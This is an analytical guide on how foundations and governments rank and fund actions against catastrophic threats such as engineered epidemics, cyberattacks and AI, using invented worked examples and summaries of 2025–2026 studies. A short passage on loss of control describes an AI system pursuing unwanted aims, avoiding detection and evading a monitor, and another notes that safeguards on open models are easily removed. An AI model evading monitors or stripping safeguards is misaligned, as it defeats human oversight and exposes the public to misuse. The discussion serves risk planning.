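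An institution with enough money can also divide it between quick and slow projects. The foundation might put half into each and change the shares as forecasts change. The research institute has only a few dozen scientists, so dividing them may leave neither project with enough people to finish.

### The value of information

An institution should sometimes delay a decision to get better evidence. The value of information is how much the institution can expect that evidence to improve the decision's outcome.

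Suppose the foundation can afford only one of two actions. Action S is stricter screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. Its benefit depends on AI's "uplift" to attackers, meaning how much more they can do with an AI system than without one. Action V is better ventilation in public buildings, which helps about equally however an outbreak begins. The foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that uplift is large.

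| Deaths averted | Large uplift (30%) | Small uplift (70%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action S | 1,000 | 100 | 370 |
| Action V | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The better action, chosen after perfect evidence | 1,000 | 400 | 580 |

If the foundation has to choose now, it should choose V, which averts 400 deaths, compared with an average of 370 for S. If it could first find out for certain whether uplift is large, it would choose S if it is and V if it isn't. That would avert 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 400 = 580 deaths on average, 180 more than choosing V now, and that difference is the value of the evidence.

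If waiting for it removes a share *d* of the benefit, waiting is better only when 580 × (1 − *d*) is more than 400, which means *d* is below about 31%. If the benefits are spread evenly over ten years, a one-year wait removes 10% of them and leaves 522, so the foundation should wait. If they last only three years, the same wait removes a third and leaves 387, so the foundation should start V at once.

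With benefits spread over ten years, the foundation may do better to start V now than to wait, switching to S after a year if uplift turns out to be large. It would then avert 940 deaths if uplift is large (40 from V in the first year and 900 from S afterwards) and 400 if it is not, an average of 562. This is more than it would avert by waiting or by sticking with V. The plan works only if the foundation can stop paying for V after a year and recover the unspent money, which is a good reason to make the first grant short.

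Evidence is worth most when the choice is close. Here S becomes the better choice once the chance of large uplift passes one in three, just above the foundation's estimate of 30%. If the foundation put the chance at only 10%, V would be well ahead and perfect evidence would be worth only 60 deaths averted. The foundation should then not accept a delay that would lose more than 13% of the benefit.

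### The trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of uplift, which took place in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Righetti, whose model supplied the earlier estimates of attacks by individuals, was one of the study's two senior researchers.

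Most participants were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were turned off. Everyone worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had safety training but no instruction in the tasks, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

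Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% in the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

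So AI probably helped a little, but not enough for more people to finish. Over the weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before it came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each study group would complete the core tasks.

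| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected too much of AI, which is the opposite of the mistake Todd found in forecasts of test scores. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so their median is not very reliable.

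Parry and colleagues also asked how this result and hypothetical later ones changed the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The last column counts every such outbreak as 100,000 deaths, which is a simplification.

| What the forecasters knew or assumed | Median chance in 2028 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Before the result | 0.3% | 300 |
| After the result | 0.2% | 200 |
| A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% | 700 |
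| A later trial finds 50% success | 1.3% | 1,300 |

Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Most people therefore treated the trial as useful but modest evidence. Even a tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, raised the median risk estimate only about fourfold, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to evade the police.

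Whether the result was worth waiting for depends on the decision. The foundation would rank the outbreak below the water cyberattack only if the chance of an outbreak fell under 0.025% a year. All the medians in the table are well above that, so the trial made no difference to that ranking. It could still affect a choice between screening and ventilation, because those two options are nearly equal.

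### How much one trial can settle

Few people in this trial finished the tasks, which weakens it as evidence. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They calculated that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

This changes the calculations for actions S and V. Suppose large uplift means doubled odds, and a trial finds an effect 5% of the time even when uplift is small. The foundation picks S if the trial finds an effect and V if it does not.

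- There is a 10.8% chance that uplift is large and the trial detects it (0.3 × 0.36), so the foundation picks S and averts 1,000 deaths.
- There is a 3.5% chance of a false alarm (0.7 × 0.05), so it picks S and averts 100.
- In the remaining 85.7% of cases, it picks V and averts 400.

With the trial, an average of about 454 deaths are averted, compared with 400 with no trial and 580 with perfect evidence. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 12% of the benefit. If large uplift means tripled odds, the average with the trial rises to 521 and the limit to 23%.

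A trial that finds no effect should also lower the estimated chance of large uplift by less than the foundation might expect, because the trial could miss a real effect. The estimate should fall from 30% to 22% in the doubled-odds case and to 11% in the tripled-odds case.

Better trials are held back by a shortage of people who can run them, according to METR's article. Money is rarely the obstacle. This trial cost $1.9 million, according to the article, less than a quarter of the value American officials place on one life. But it took four people more than a year, and four leading AI models came out while participants were in the laboratory. The article proposes a trial every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

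### From mid-2025 models to late-2026 models

The models in the trial are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

The best reason to expect a different result today is that the AI models made serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found this in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one core task, only 29 people had used an approach that could have worked, though earlier figures suggested that 56 had reached the hands-on stage with the right materials. Of those 29, 12 succeeded (41%), about twice the rate the earlier count implied.

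Bad advice was therefore part of the problem, and better models will give less of it. But the 41% probably overstates novices' ability, since the people who avoided the models' mistakes may already have been the most capable. It also covers only one of the three tasks.

Computer-based tests had already suggested that AI helps novices more with planning than with hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those using only the internet. But on one set of long virology questions, AI made no clear difference.

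Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers lacking them. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, though experienced scientists can misjudge beginners, as the virologists' forecasts showed. Their warning is still sensible, because a patient attacker can overcome inexperience by practising.

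Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning exercise in which novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Plans written with Beam scored lower. No participant entered a laboratory, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether either model would help someone finish the work. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces a test of how well AI interprets raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. GPT-6 Astra improved on an earlier model, but the test involves no novices.

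The trial's figure of 6.6% for people without AI is still a reasonable starting point, after years of disagreement among researchers about how many beginners could do this work. Its figure for people with AI is probably too low for today's models, by an unknown amount. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% success with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but they answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. For now, a health department could keep 0.2% as its central estimate, treat 0.7% as a serious possibility, and check whether its first choice of action is the same at both.

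### Deciding without information that may never come

Some evidence that would improve a ranking is secret, and waiting will not reveal it. Intelligence agencies may know whether anyone is planning a biological attack, but they will not tell a foundation. AI companies test models they have not released. Biologists who know exactly which obstacles an attacker would face have good reasons not to write them down.

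Information of this kind can greatly change estimates. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic was the main reason Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast forward. Even published tests may understate what AI can do. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that after two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyberattack test, the institute said their abilities probably exceeded what it had shared. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours to finish the test, which the institute had spent five months building.

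An institution can often use secret evidence without seeing it. The foundation choosing between S and V only needs to know whether the chance of large uplift is above one in three. A government adviser with access to classified material may be able to answer yes or no, or say that the foundation's estimate looks too low. A yes from an adviser the foundation cannot question deserves some caution, particularly if the adviser's department would gain from the decision.

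The same approach works for hazardous details. Each biologist on a panel can give a probability and say how confident they are, without describing a method to the foundation or to the other panelists. The foundation then can't check their reasoning, but it can partly make up for that by asking people with different backgrounds and comparing their past forecasts with results.

A planner who has no tests of unreleased models can assume that the leading companies have better models than the public can use, and redo the ranking as if AI were a year more advanced. If the order stays the same, the missing tests would not have changed the decision. If it changes, the institution should favour actions that do well in both rankings, or make a smaller commitment that it can revise.

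When none of this helps, the institution should choose using the estimates it has and record which assumption the choice depends on. Leaving the money unspent until the secret comes out is also a choice, with the same drawbacks as any other delay.

### When to rank again

A ranking needs revision dates, because an institution that waits until the evidence seems strong enough will tend to put the work off. The entries below would suit a ranking made in December 2026. The 30% and 39% limits come from the invented comparison of three projects, so each institution would have to work out its own limits.

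| Date or event | What to check | When to change the order |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | New forecasts of AI's arrival | The chance of AI overtaking experts before 2029 falls below 30% or rises above 39% |
| 30 June 2027 | Laboratory trials with 2026 models | Success with AI is at least 15 percentage points higher than without it |
| Within a month of a release | Models whose weights anyone can download | Tests show substantial help with biological or cyberattacks |
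| When a new rule takes effect | How much of the threat the rule already removes | The next action on the list becomes more useful than the first |
| 31 December 2027 | Whether AI has replaced top human researchers | It has not, and long projects deserve more weight |

The first date fits the AI Futures Project's tentative plan to update its forecasts quarterly. For the second, METR's article gives 15 points as an example of a result that would have clearer policy implications. If no trial has appeared by the end of June, the institution should rank the threats again anyway, using whatever shorter tests exist.

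In November, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* listed a report in *Science* that the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and that biosecurity experts had welcomed them with reservations. A foundation that had planned to pay for better screening should find out what the rules require of sellers, because its money may add less now than it would have before them.

On the final date, the institution can check the forecasts as well as its ranking. If 2027 ends without AI that can replace the best researchers, and nobody has deliberately slowed its development, Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong about the year, and Erdil's longer estimate will deserve more weight. Between these dates, the institution should keep to its order unless one of the listed events occurs, because moving staff between projects delays the benefits of both.

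## Tractability: from ranking threats to ranking actions

Working on a threat may be a poor use of an institution's next $1 million, even if the threat is large and urgent. The money might change very little, or others might already have paid for everything that works. Funders often judge whether a problem is worth funding by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. The funder Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours turned it into a formula.

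### Three ratios

- *Importance*, or scale, is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- *Tractability*, or solvability, is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources.

The formula multiplies them:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra $) = good done ÷ extra $

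"% solved" and "% more resources" each appear once above the line and once below it, so they cancel, leaving the good done by each extra dollar. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Natural pandemics | Laboratory accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 50,000 deaths | 2,000 deaths |
| Deaths averted by solving 1% | 500 | 20 |
| Share solved by 1% more money | 0.05% | 0.1% |
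| Current spending per year | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.01% | 2% |
| Deaths averted by an extra $1 million | 0.25 | 4 |

Natural pandemics kill 25 times as many people here as laboratory accidents do, but an extra $1 million does 16 times as much good against the accidents, mainly because so little money goes to preventing them.

All three factors have to describe the same problem. A health department that counted deaths from every infectious disease, but only the money spent on pandemic planning, would make the problem look far more neglected than it is. Some spending also helps indirectly, as when drug companies reduce pandemic deaths while pursuing other aims. 80,000 Hours usually leaves such indirect work out of neglectedness and allows for it by lowering the estimate of tractability.

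The formula is true by definition, whether or not returns diminish, but neglectedness is a useful sign only if they do. Returns usually diminish because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on priority-setting, argues that expected benefits often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Under that pattern, each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, so an extra dollar does half as much good in a field that already has twice the money.

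Returns can also diminish more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, treated returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, according to *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*. For the charity evaluator GiveWell, it used a gentler curve, in which the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending raised to the power of 0.375. If one field has ten times as much money as another, an extra dollar does 10% as much good there on the logarithmic curve and 42% as much on the gentler one. Neglect is therefore a much weaker reason to choose a field if the gentler curve applies.

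Logarithmic returns also limit how far problems can differ in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that a 100-fold difference requires that one problem is unusually easy, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the other problem. A trustee who thinks loss of control is a thousand times less tractable than vaccination should be able to explain why no plan for it could work.

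### Why adding scores gives a different answer

80,000 Hours also let people add scores instead of multiplying ratios. This works because two extra points mean a tenfold difference on every factor. Adding works similarly on a risk matrix with evenly stepped bands.

A committee that scores each factor from 1 to 5 and adds the scores usually isn't comparing how much good an extra dollar would do, because a step can mean different amounts on different factors. Suppose problem A scores 5 for importance, 3 for tractability and 2 for neglectedness, a total of 10. Problem B scores 3, 5 and 3, a total of 11. If each step means a factor of ten for importance and neglectedness but only two for tractability, A is 100 times as important as B, a quarter as tractable and a tenth as neglected. An extra dollar then does 2.5 times as much good on A, although B has the higher total.

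Scores on a proper logarithmic scale are still rough. 80,000 Hours have reasonable confidence in a gap of four points or more (a factor of 100), and treat three points or less as closer to a tie. By that standard, the 16-fold advantage of laboratory accidents in the table, about 2.4 points, is closer to a tie. They also doubt the 10,000-fold differences that sometimes appear in their own scores, partly because a very high score may be a mistake.

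### Objections to the formula

Work on some problems brings almost no benefit until it is finished. *Against neglectedness*, an essay from 2017, gives eliminating a disease and developing a vaccine as examples. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, so it makes little sense to ask how many lives the first 1% of the work saves. Returns need not diminish either, since every hour of work is equally necessary.

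However, people rarely know in advance how much work a vaccine will take. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, also by Cotton-Barratt, models a problem that people solve completely once their spending reaches an unknown threshold. Suppose a vaccine will cost between $10 million and $10 billion, and the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the ten doublings in that range. Judged before any money is spent, the step from $10 million to $20 million has a 10% chance of success, and so does the step from $5 billion to $10 billion. Expected returns are therefore logarithmic, even though the result is all or nothing. 80,000 Hours similarly gives a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same score as a guaranteed 10% reduction in the problem.

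This reply works less well when the threshold is known. If a vaccine factory costs $200 million and the foundation has $20 million, its money achieves nothing unless others pay the rest. The foundation should then estimate how much its contribution raises the chance that someone builds the factory.

Ranking projects by value for money can also fail when the projects are large and indivisible. Suppose an institution with $10 million could fund either an $8 million project that averts 400 deaths or two $5 million projects that avert 240 and 230. The $8 million project averts the most deaths per dollar, but the remaining $2 million is not enough to fund either of the others. Funding the two smaller projects averts 470 deaths. An institution that can afford only a few large projects should compare combinations of them.

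*Against neglectedness* also points out that the formula fails when nobody has worked on a problem, because any spending is then an infinite percentage increase. 80,000 Hours avoid this by assuming that a problem already gets at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for a quick comparison, but a foundation entering a field where nobody has worked would do better to estimate what its first grant would achieve.

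When a problem is neglected for a good reason, as with ageing, the full formula still works because the problem will score low on tractability. The danger is in using neglect alone as a shortcut. The essay objects that people dismiss climate change just because it receives a lot of money, whereas an entrepreneur would find it strange to avoid an industry because others had invested in it. Existing funding may also have missed the best opportunities in a field. Of 76 British animal charities on one list, the essay's author counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which the author considers by far the most important near-term issue in that field.

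80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other donors would solve the problem anyway. For example, companies have little reason to develop a treatment that will sell only in a rare emergency, so a shortage of private funding does not show that the research is hopeless.

The essay's most useful objection is that the middle terms cancel when the three factors are multiplied, so an institution could estimate the good done per dollar directly. This is right whenever the institution has a particular action in mind. The three factors are more useful before it has one, when it is deciding which fields to search for actions.

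### The value of an action

For a specific action, the calculation is shorter:

value per dollar = expected loss × share removed ÷ cost

Suppose laboratory accidents kill 2,000 people a year on average, and spending $10 million a year on extra inspectors would prevent 2% of those deaths. The inspectors would prevent 40 deaths a year, or four for each $1 million. This matches the result in the earlier table, but the calculation doesn't require an estimate of how much the world spends on laboratory safety.

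An estimate of an action's value should account for the harm it does elsewhere. Restricting access to biological data could slow medical research, as Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, told Axios that tiered access could keep the most sensitive data available to legitimate scientists. If tiered access works, the restriction does less harm to research and its value per dollar rises.

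### Estimating the share removed

The share removed is usually the hardest number to find. One way to estimate it is to list the steps an event must pass through and identify which ones the action blocks. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra explains that the steps of a biological attack include obtaining materials, making and testing the agent, turning it into a weapon and releasing it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the steps of a deliberate attack and of a laboratory accident, and matches existing safeguard proposals to each step.

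A planner can turn such a list of steps into a number as follows:

1. Estimate what share of the threat passes through the step that the action affects.
2. Estimate how much of that the action would stop.
3. Take away the part that would get through by another route.
4. Multiply by how much the institution raises the chance that the action happens.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of attackers would need to order synthetic genetic material, stricter screening of orders would stop 70% of those, and a third of the people stopped would find another way. Screening would then remove 28% of the threat (0.6 × 0.7 × ⅔). A government that can require screening that would not otherwise happen can credit itself with the whole 28%. A foundation whose campaign raises the chance of such a law by ten percentage points can credit itself with an expected reduction of 2.8%.

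The chances of success at each step multiply, so halving any one of them halves the overall risk, as long as attackers can't bypass that step. A mundane step that nearly every attacker must take may therefore be a better target for intervention than a more alarming one that few need.

The third part of the calculation matters a great deal for AI safeguards. RAND tested several models that anyone can download and found that their capabilities were close to those of the leading models and that their safeguards were easy and cheap to remove. If an attacker can switch to such a model, a filter on one company's chatbot reduces the threat much less than one would expect from the number of requests it blocks. Guerra is unsure whether developers will ever be able to build safeguards that resist tampering.

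The same method works for loss of control, although the numbers are even less certain. For operators to lose control of an AI system, it would have to pursue an aim they did not want, avoid detection, and gain enough access or resources that they could not stop it. If the research institute built a monitor that caught half of such behaviour in tests, 50% would be an optimistic estimate of the share of the risk it would remove, because a more capable system might evade the monitor and some companies might not use it.

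Surveys can help check estimates of how much risk a measure would remove. Biology experts expected a package of AI and DNA-screening safeguards to remove about two thirds of the risk of a human-caused epidemic, so a planner should be suspicious of an estimate that one measure in the package would remove more than that.

### Seven strategies to develop first

Few institutions have time to estimate the share removed for every possible measure, so they need a shortlist. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, made one for biological threats that people create with AI's help. They collected proposals from earlier reports, most of which covered only one or a few measures, and arranged them by the steps of creating such a threat. They then judged how feasible each was and how much impact it would probably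 have. They gave priority to developing seven strategies, which contain twelve separate measures:

- removing dangerous knowledge from AI models (five of the twelve measures);
- filtering what people ask of biological design tools, which are AI systems specialised in biology, and what the tools produce;
- using AI agents for biosecurity;
- paying people who find and report safety flaws;
- enforcing existing protections on materials and equipment;
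- improving disease surveillance and the ability to trace an outbreak to its source;
- checking metadata and audit logs before making DNA.

This is a sensible list of things to develop, but much of the evidence behind it is thin. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any protection against misuse. Nobody outside the developers tests whether those protections work, so a judgment about the impact of filters on these tools is close to a guess. Disease surveillance and the enforcement of existing rules have a longer history, so judgments about them deserve more trust.

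The judgments are also older than the publication date suggests. Dettman and colleagues released a version with seven priority strategies in September 2025, before the 2026 models existed.

Feasibility and impact have to be multiplied, like the other factors. A measure with a 90% chance of working that would remove 2% of a threat removes 1.8% on average, while one with a 20% chance of removing 15% removes 3%. A committee that prefers "feasible" measures could easily choose the first. The committee would also need to know what each measure costs and whether its own institution could carry it out.

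### Layers that fail in different ways

RAND (2026) published its own nine measures in August. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the researchers considered what different kinds of attacker could do at each step from first idea to finished weapon, and where each measure would slow them down.

| Purpose | Number | What the measures include |
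|---|---|---|
| Restrict information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, controlled access to sensitive AI systems |
| Restrict materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Monitoring of AI use, sharing of warning signs |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, tracing the attacker, rapid response to outbreaks |

RAND does not know how quickly AI will improve or who might attack first, so it chose measures that would work in a range of futures. Cutting off materials and information may stop a person with little money or training. A state or a rich group can probably get around those barriers, but it might give up if it expected to be caught or to achieve little.

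Layered safeguards should differ in which attackers they stop. If three safeguards each stop half of all attackers and their failures are unrelated, 12.5% of attackers get past all three. But if half the attackers are amateurs, whom each safeguard stops 80% of the time, and half are experts, whom each stops 20% of the time, 26% get through. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would lower this to 21%. One that stopped half of each group would lower it to 13%, even though either would stop half of all attackers on its own.

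Layers also overlap, so adding up their separate effects overstates the total. If screening alone would remove 40% of a threat and surveillance alone 30%, the two together would remove 58% (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), provided they work independently. Once an institution has adopted screening, adding surveillance removes only another 18 percentage points. The institution should re-estimate the effects of the remaining actions after each choice.

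Some layers depend on what others do. A pattern of behaviour may look harmless to each company that sees part of it, but suspicious once they combine their records. A single company adds very little if it has no particular partner to share its warnings with, which is another example of the threshold problem. RAND also found that several measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, and that some will take years to build.

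*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January workshop where RAND and the organisation Helena brought together 22 people, including AI researchers, biotechnology leaders and ethicists. Small teams took different parts of the problem, such as AI capabilities, supply chains and gaps in regulation. They looked for measures that would apply broadly, and wrote down what each depended on, how it might fail and what it would sacrifice. In May, a second group of 15 turned the results into plans with resources and ways to measure success.

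Writing down how a measure might fail takes little effort, and any institution could do it. It can show, for example, that two measures would both fail if one government withdrew, so they are not really two layers. The workshop's choices are still the opinions of a small group. Their resemblance to the other two lists adds little support, because Aurelia Attal-Juncqua is an author of all three publications and several others worked on two of them.

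### Measures that work against several threats

An institution that ranks actions separately for each threat can miss the best action overall. In this invented example, natural pandemics cause 5,000 expected deaths a year, deliberate epidemics cause 2,000, and all three measures cost the same.

| Measure | Natural pandemics | Deliberate epidemics | Total deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | 250 (5%) | 120 (6%) | 370 |
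| Controls on live animal markets | 300 (6%) | 0 | 300 |
| Screening of DNA orders | 0 | 280 (14%) | 280 |

A team working only on natural pandemics would choose market controls, and a team working only on deliberate epidemics would choose screening. Surveillance would be second choice for both teams, but it averts the most deaths across the two threats combined. A government that gives each threat to a different department could miss it.

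War on the Rocks (2026) argues that combining defences against natural and deliberate outbreaks used to make sense but no longer does, because attackers can now use AI to design threats that evade surveillance built for natural diseases and defeat stockpiled treatments. This is a good reason to estimate the share removed separately for each threat. In the example, surveillance ranks first as long as it removes more than 2.5% of the deliberate threat. If it removed only 2%, its total would fall to 290 and market controls would rank first.

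It is a weaker reason to build two separate systems, because surveillance can also look for unknown diseases. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommends more wastewater monitoring and genetic sequencing that can detect unfamiliar organisms. It also calls for monitoring, response and recovery that work whether an event is natural, accidental or deliberate.

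General measures would also help against natural pandemics on the scale RAND planned for. The 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people, compared with about 7 million confirmed deaths from COVID-19 (Guerra, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, RAND, 2026).

A rapid response may even discourage attackers, because they would expect to do less harm. A planner can count this benefit, but shouldn't also count lives saved by responding to the attacks it prevents. If better preparation prevents 10% of attacks and saves 20% of the people who would have died in the rest, it reduces deaths by 28%, not 30%.

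### Counting AI-enabled epidemics once

A biology team and an AI team can easily both count an epidemic that someone starts with AI's help. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 expected deaths from deliberate epidemics come from attacks that need AI. If the biology team lists all 2,000 and the AI team lists the same 800 under misuse of AI, the total becomes 2,800. Screening then appears to avert 392 deaths instead of 280, and it ranks above market controls because 800 deaths were counted twice.

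The same mistake can happen with published estimates. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year in the AI scenario already includes the 2,000 in the baseline, so only the other 12,000 belong in a separate row for AI.

The simplest rule is to count each event in only one row. An attack belongs under "without AI help" if the attacker used a chatbot for convenience and would still have been dangerous without it. An epidemic started by an AI system that nobody could stop belongs under "loss of control". The planner can still credit screening or surveillance with the deaths it would avert in every row. As a check, the planner can add up the epidemic deaths in all the rows and compare the total with a separate estimate for all epidemics.

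## How a government sets its order

Governments can take more kinds of action against catastrophic threats than foundations or research groups can. But they budget annually, face elections, split their work among departments, and owe their first duty to their own citizens. Each of these limits can lead a government to give a large threat lower priority.

### What only governments can do

A government's most important power is compulsion. It can require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, or refuse a licence to an unsafe laboratory. In the earlier example, a government that passed a screening law removed 28% of the threat, while a foundation that campaigned for one removed 2.8%. Measures that work only if everyone takes part therefore rank much higher for a government than for a foundation.

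Laws do little without people to enforce them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave the example of early laws on child labour in factories, which achieved little until the country created an inspectorate in 1833. The inspectorate began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. If a new law comes with too few inspectors, a planner should lower the estimated share of the risk it will remove.

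Governments can also stockpile vaccines and protective equipment that may never be needed, which few companies would do at their own expense. This ability moves pandemics higher on a government's list of priorities.

Intelligence agencies can rank a threat highly even when there are no publicly known cases of it. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports that Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said he would "attach greatest weight" to biological weapons among the misuses of AI, although nobody had yet used AI in this way. MI5 is setting up an AI Threat Assessment Centre with the police and cyber agencies. Outsiders can't check McCallum's evidence, but he has seen more of it than any foundation will see.

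Finally, governments negotiate with one another. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the White House had barred Britain from testing the latest American AI models, but reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. Britain needed to negotiate because American and Chinese companies lead AI development, and Britain has little power to compel them. The United States can remove a larger share of the threat from loss of control, so the American government should rank it higher than the British government does, even if both expect the same number of deaths.

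Cyberattacks are harder for any government to prevent because each company runs its own computers, as Britain's security minister acknowledged in *security ministers speech to cyberuk 2026* (2026). The government can set standards, share intelligence and give guidance, but it cannot make every organisation's decisions for it.

### How the limits change the order

In this invented example, a government compares three measures that cost £50 million each. The columns show how many deaths each would avert.

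| Measure | Worldwide, ten years | At home, ten years | At home, before an election in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance in poorer countries | 2,000 | 100 | 30 |
| A safer laboratory for dangerous diseases | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Cyber defences for hospitals | 150 | 150 | 45 |

Surveillance ranks first if the government counts people worldwide, but last if it counts only its own citizens over ten years. The laboratory is the best choice in the second case, but it takes more than three years to build. A minister who thinks only about the next election would choose the cyber defences, which rank last when people worldwide are counted.

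Annual budgets add to this problem, because putting off maintenance for one more year usually looks cheap. Britain's animal disease laboratories at Weybridge deteriorated until the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, warned of a "very high" risk of site failure. In June 2025 the government committed £1 billion to a new biosecurity centre there. A minister said this came "after years of chronic underfunding", according to the environment department's *Greater security delivered for the British people with record billion-pound investment*. The centre should open in 2033–34, according to The Independent's *New biosecurity centre to tackle pandemics and animal disease gets £1bn funding*. Britain will hold at least one general election before then. A government can make such projects more likely to survive by committing money for several years and setting earlier milestones. At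 Weybridge, the first interim laboratories are due in 2027 and 2028.

Dividing a government into departments favours threats that clearly belong to one of them. A health department will always put forward pandemics, but perhaps no department will put forward loss of control of AI. Departments also have less reason to fund measures that benefit several of them, because the one that funds a measure pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. Sharing the cost can solve this. In October 2026 the departments for environment, health and foreign affairs helped to fund 18 research projects on human, animal and plant diseases, worth more than £54 million in total, according to the Science and Technology Facilities Council's *UK government and UKRI invest £54m to tackle biosecurity threats*.

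A government with a duty to its own citizens can still spend abroad, since an outbreak that doctors stop in another country never reaches home. Because of that duty, though, an official has to estimate the benefit at home separately. In the table, the benefit of surveillance at home is only a twentieth of the worldwide total.

### What officials said about catastrophic risk

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, though not all worked directly on catastrophic threats. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others came from companies and civil society groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. The sample is too small to represent officials in general, and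 much has happened since, but the interviews are useful background on how people working in policy experience these limits.

Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements could handle a catastrophe. Several thought governments change only after a disaster. One adviser, speaking shortly before COVID-19, compared pandemics to terrorism, which the United States took seriously only after September 2001. An epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because others treat emergencies as unpredictable exceptions.

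The participants disagreed about why governments neglect the long term. Some blamed incentives, including competition between states and between UN agencies for budgets. Another blamed a lack of time, comparing lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The difference matters because a lack of time is much easier to fix. One interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to make a small wording change in a directive. The change sent a significant amount of money to ethics research on a catastrophic risk, although the member did not really care about the subject.

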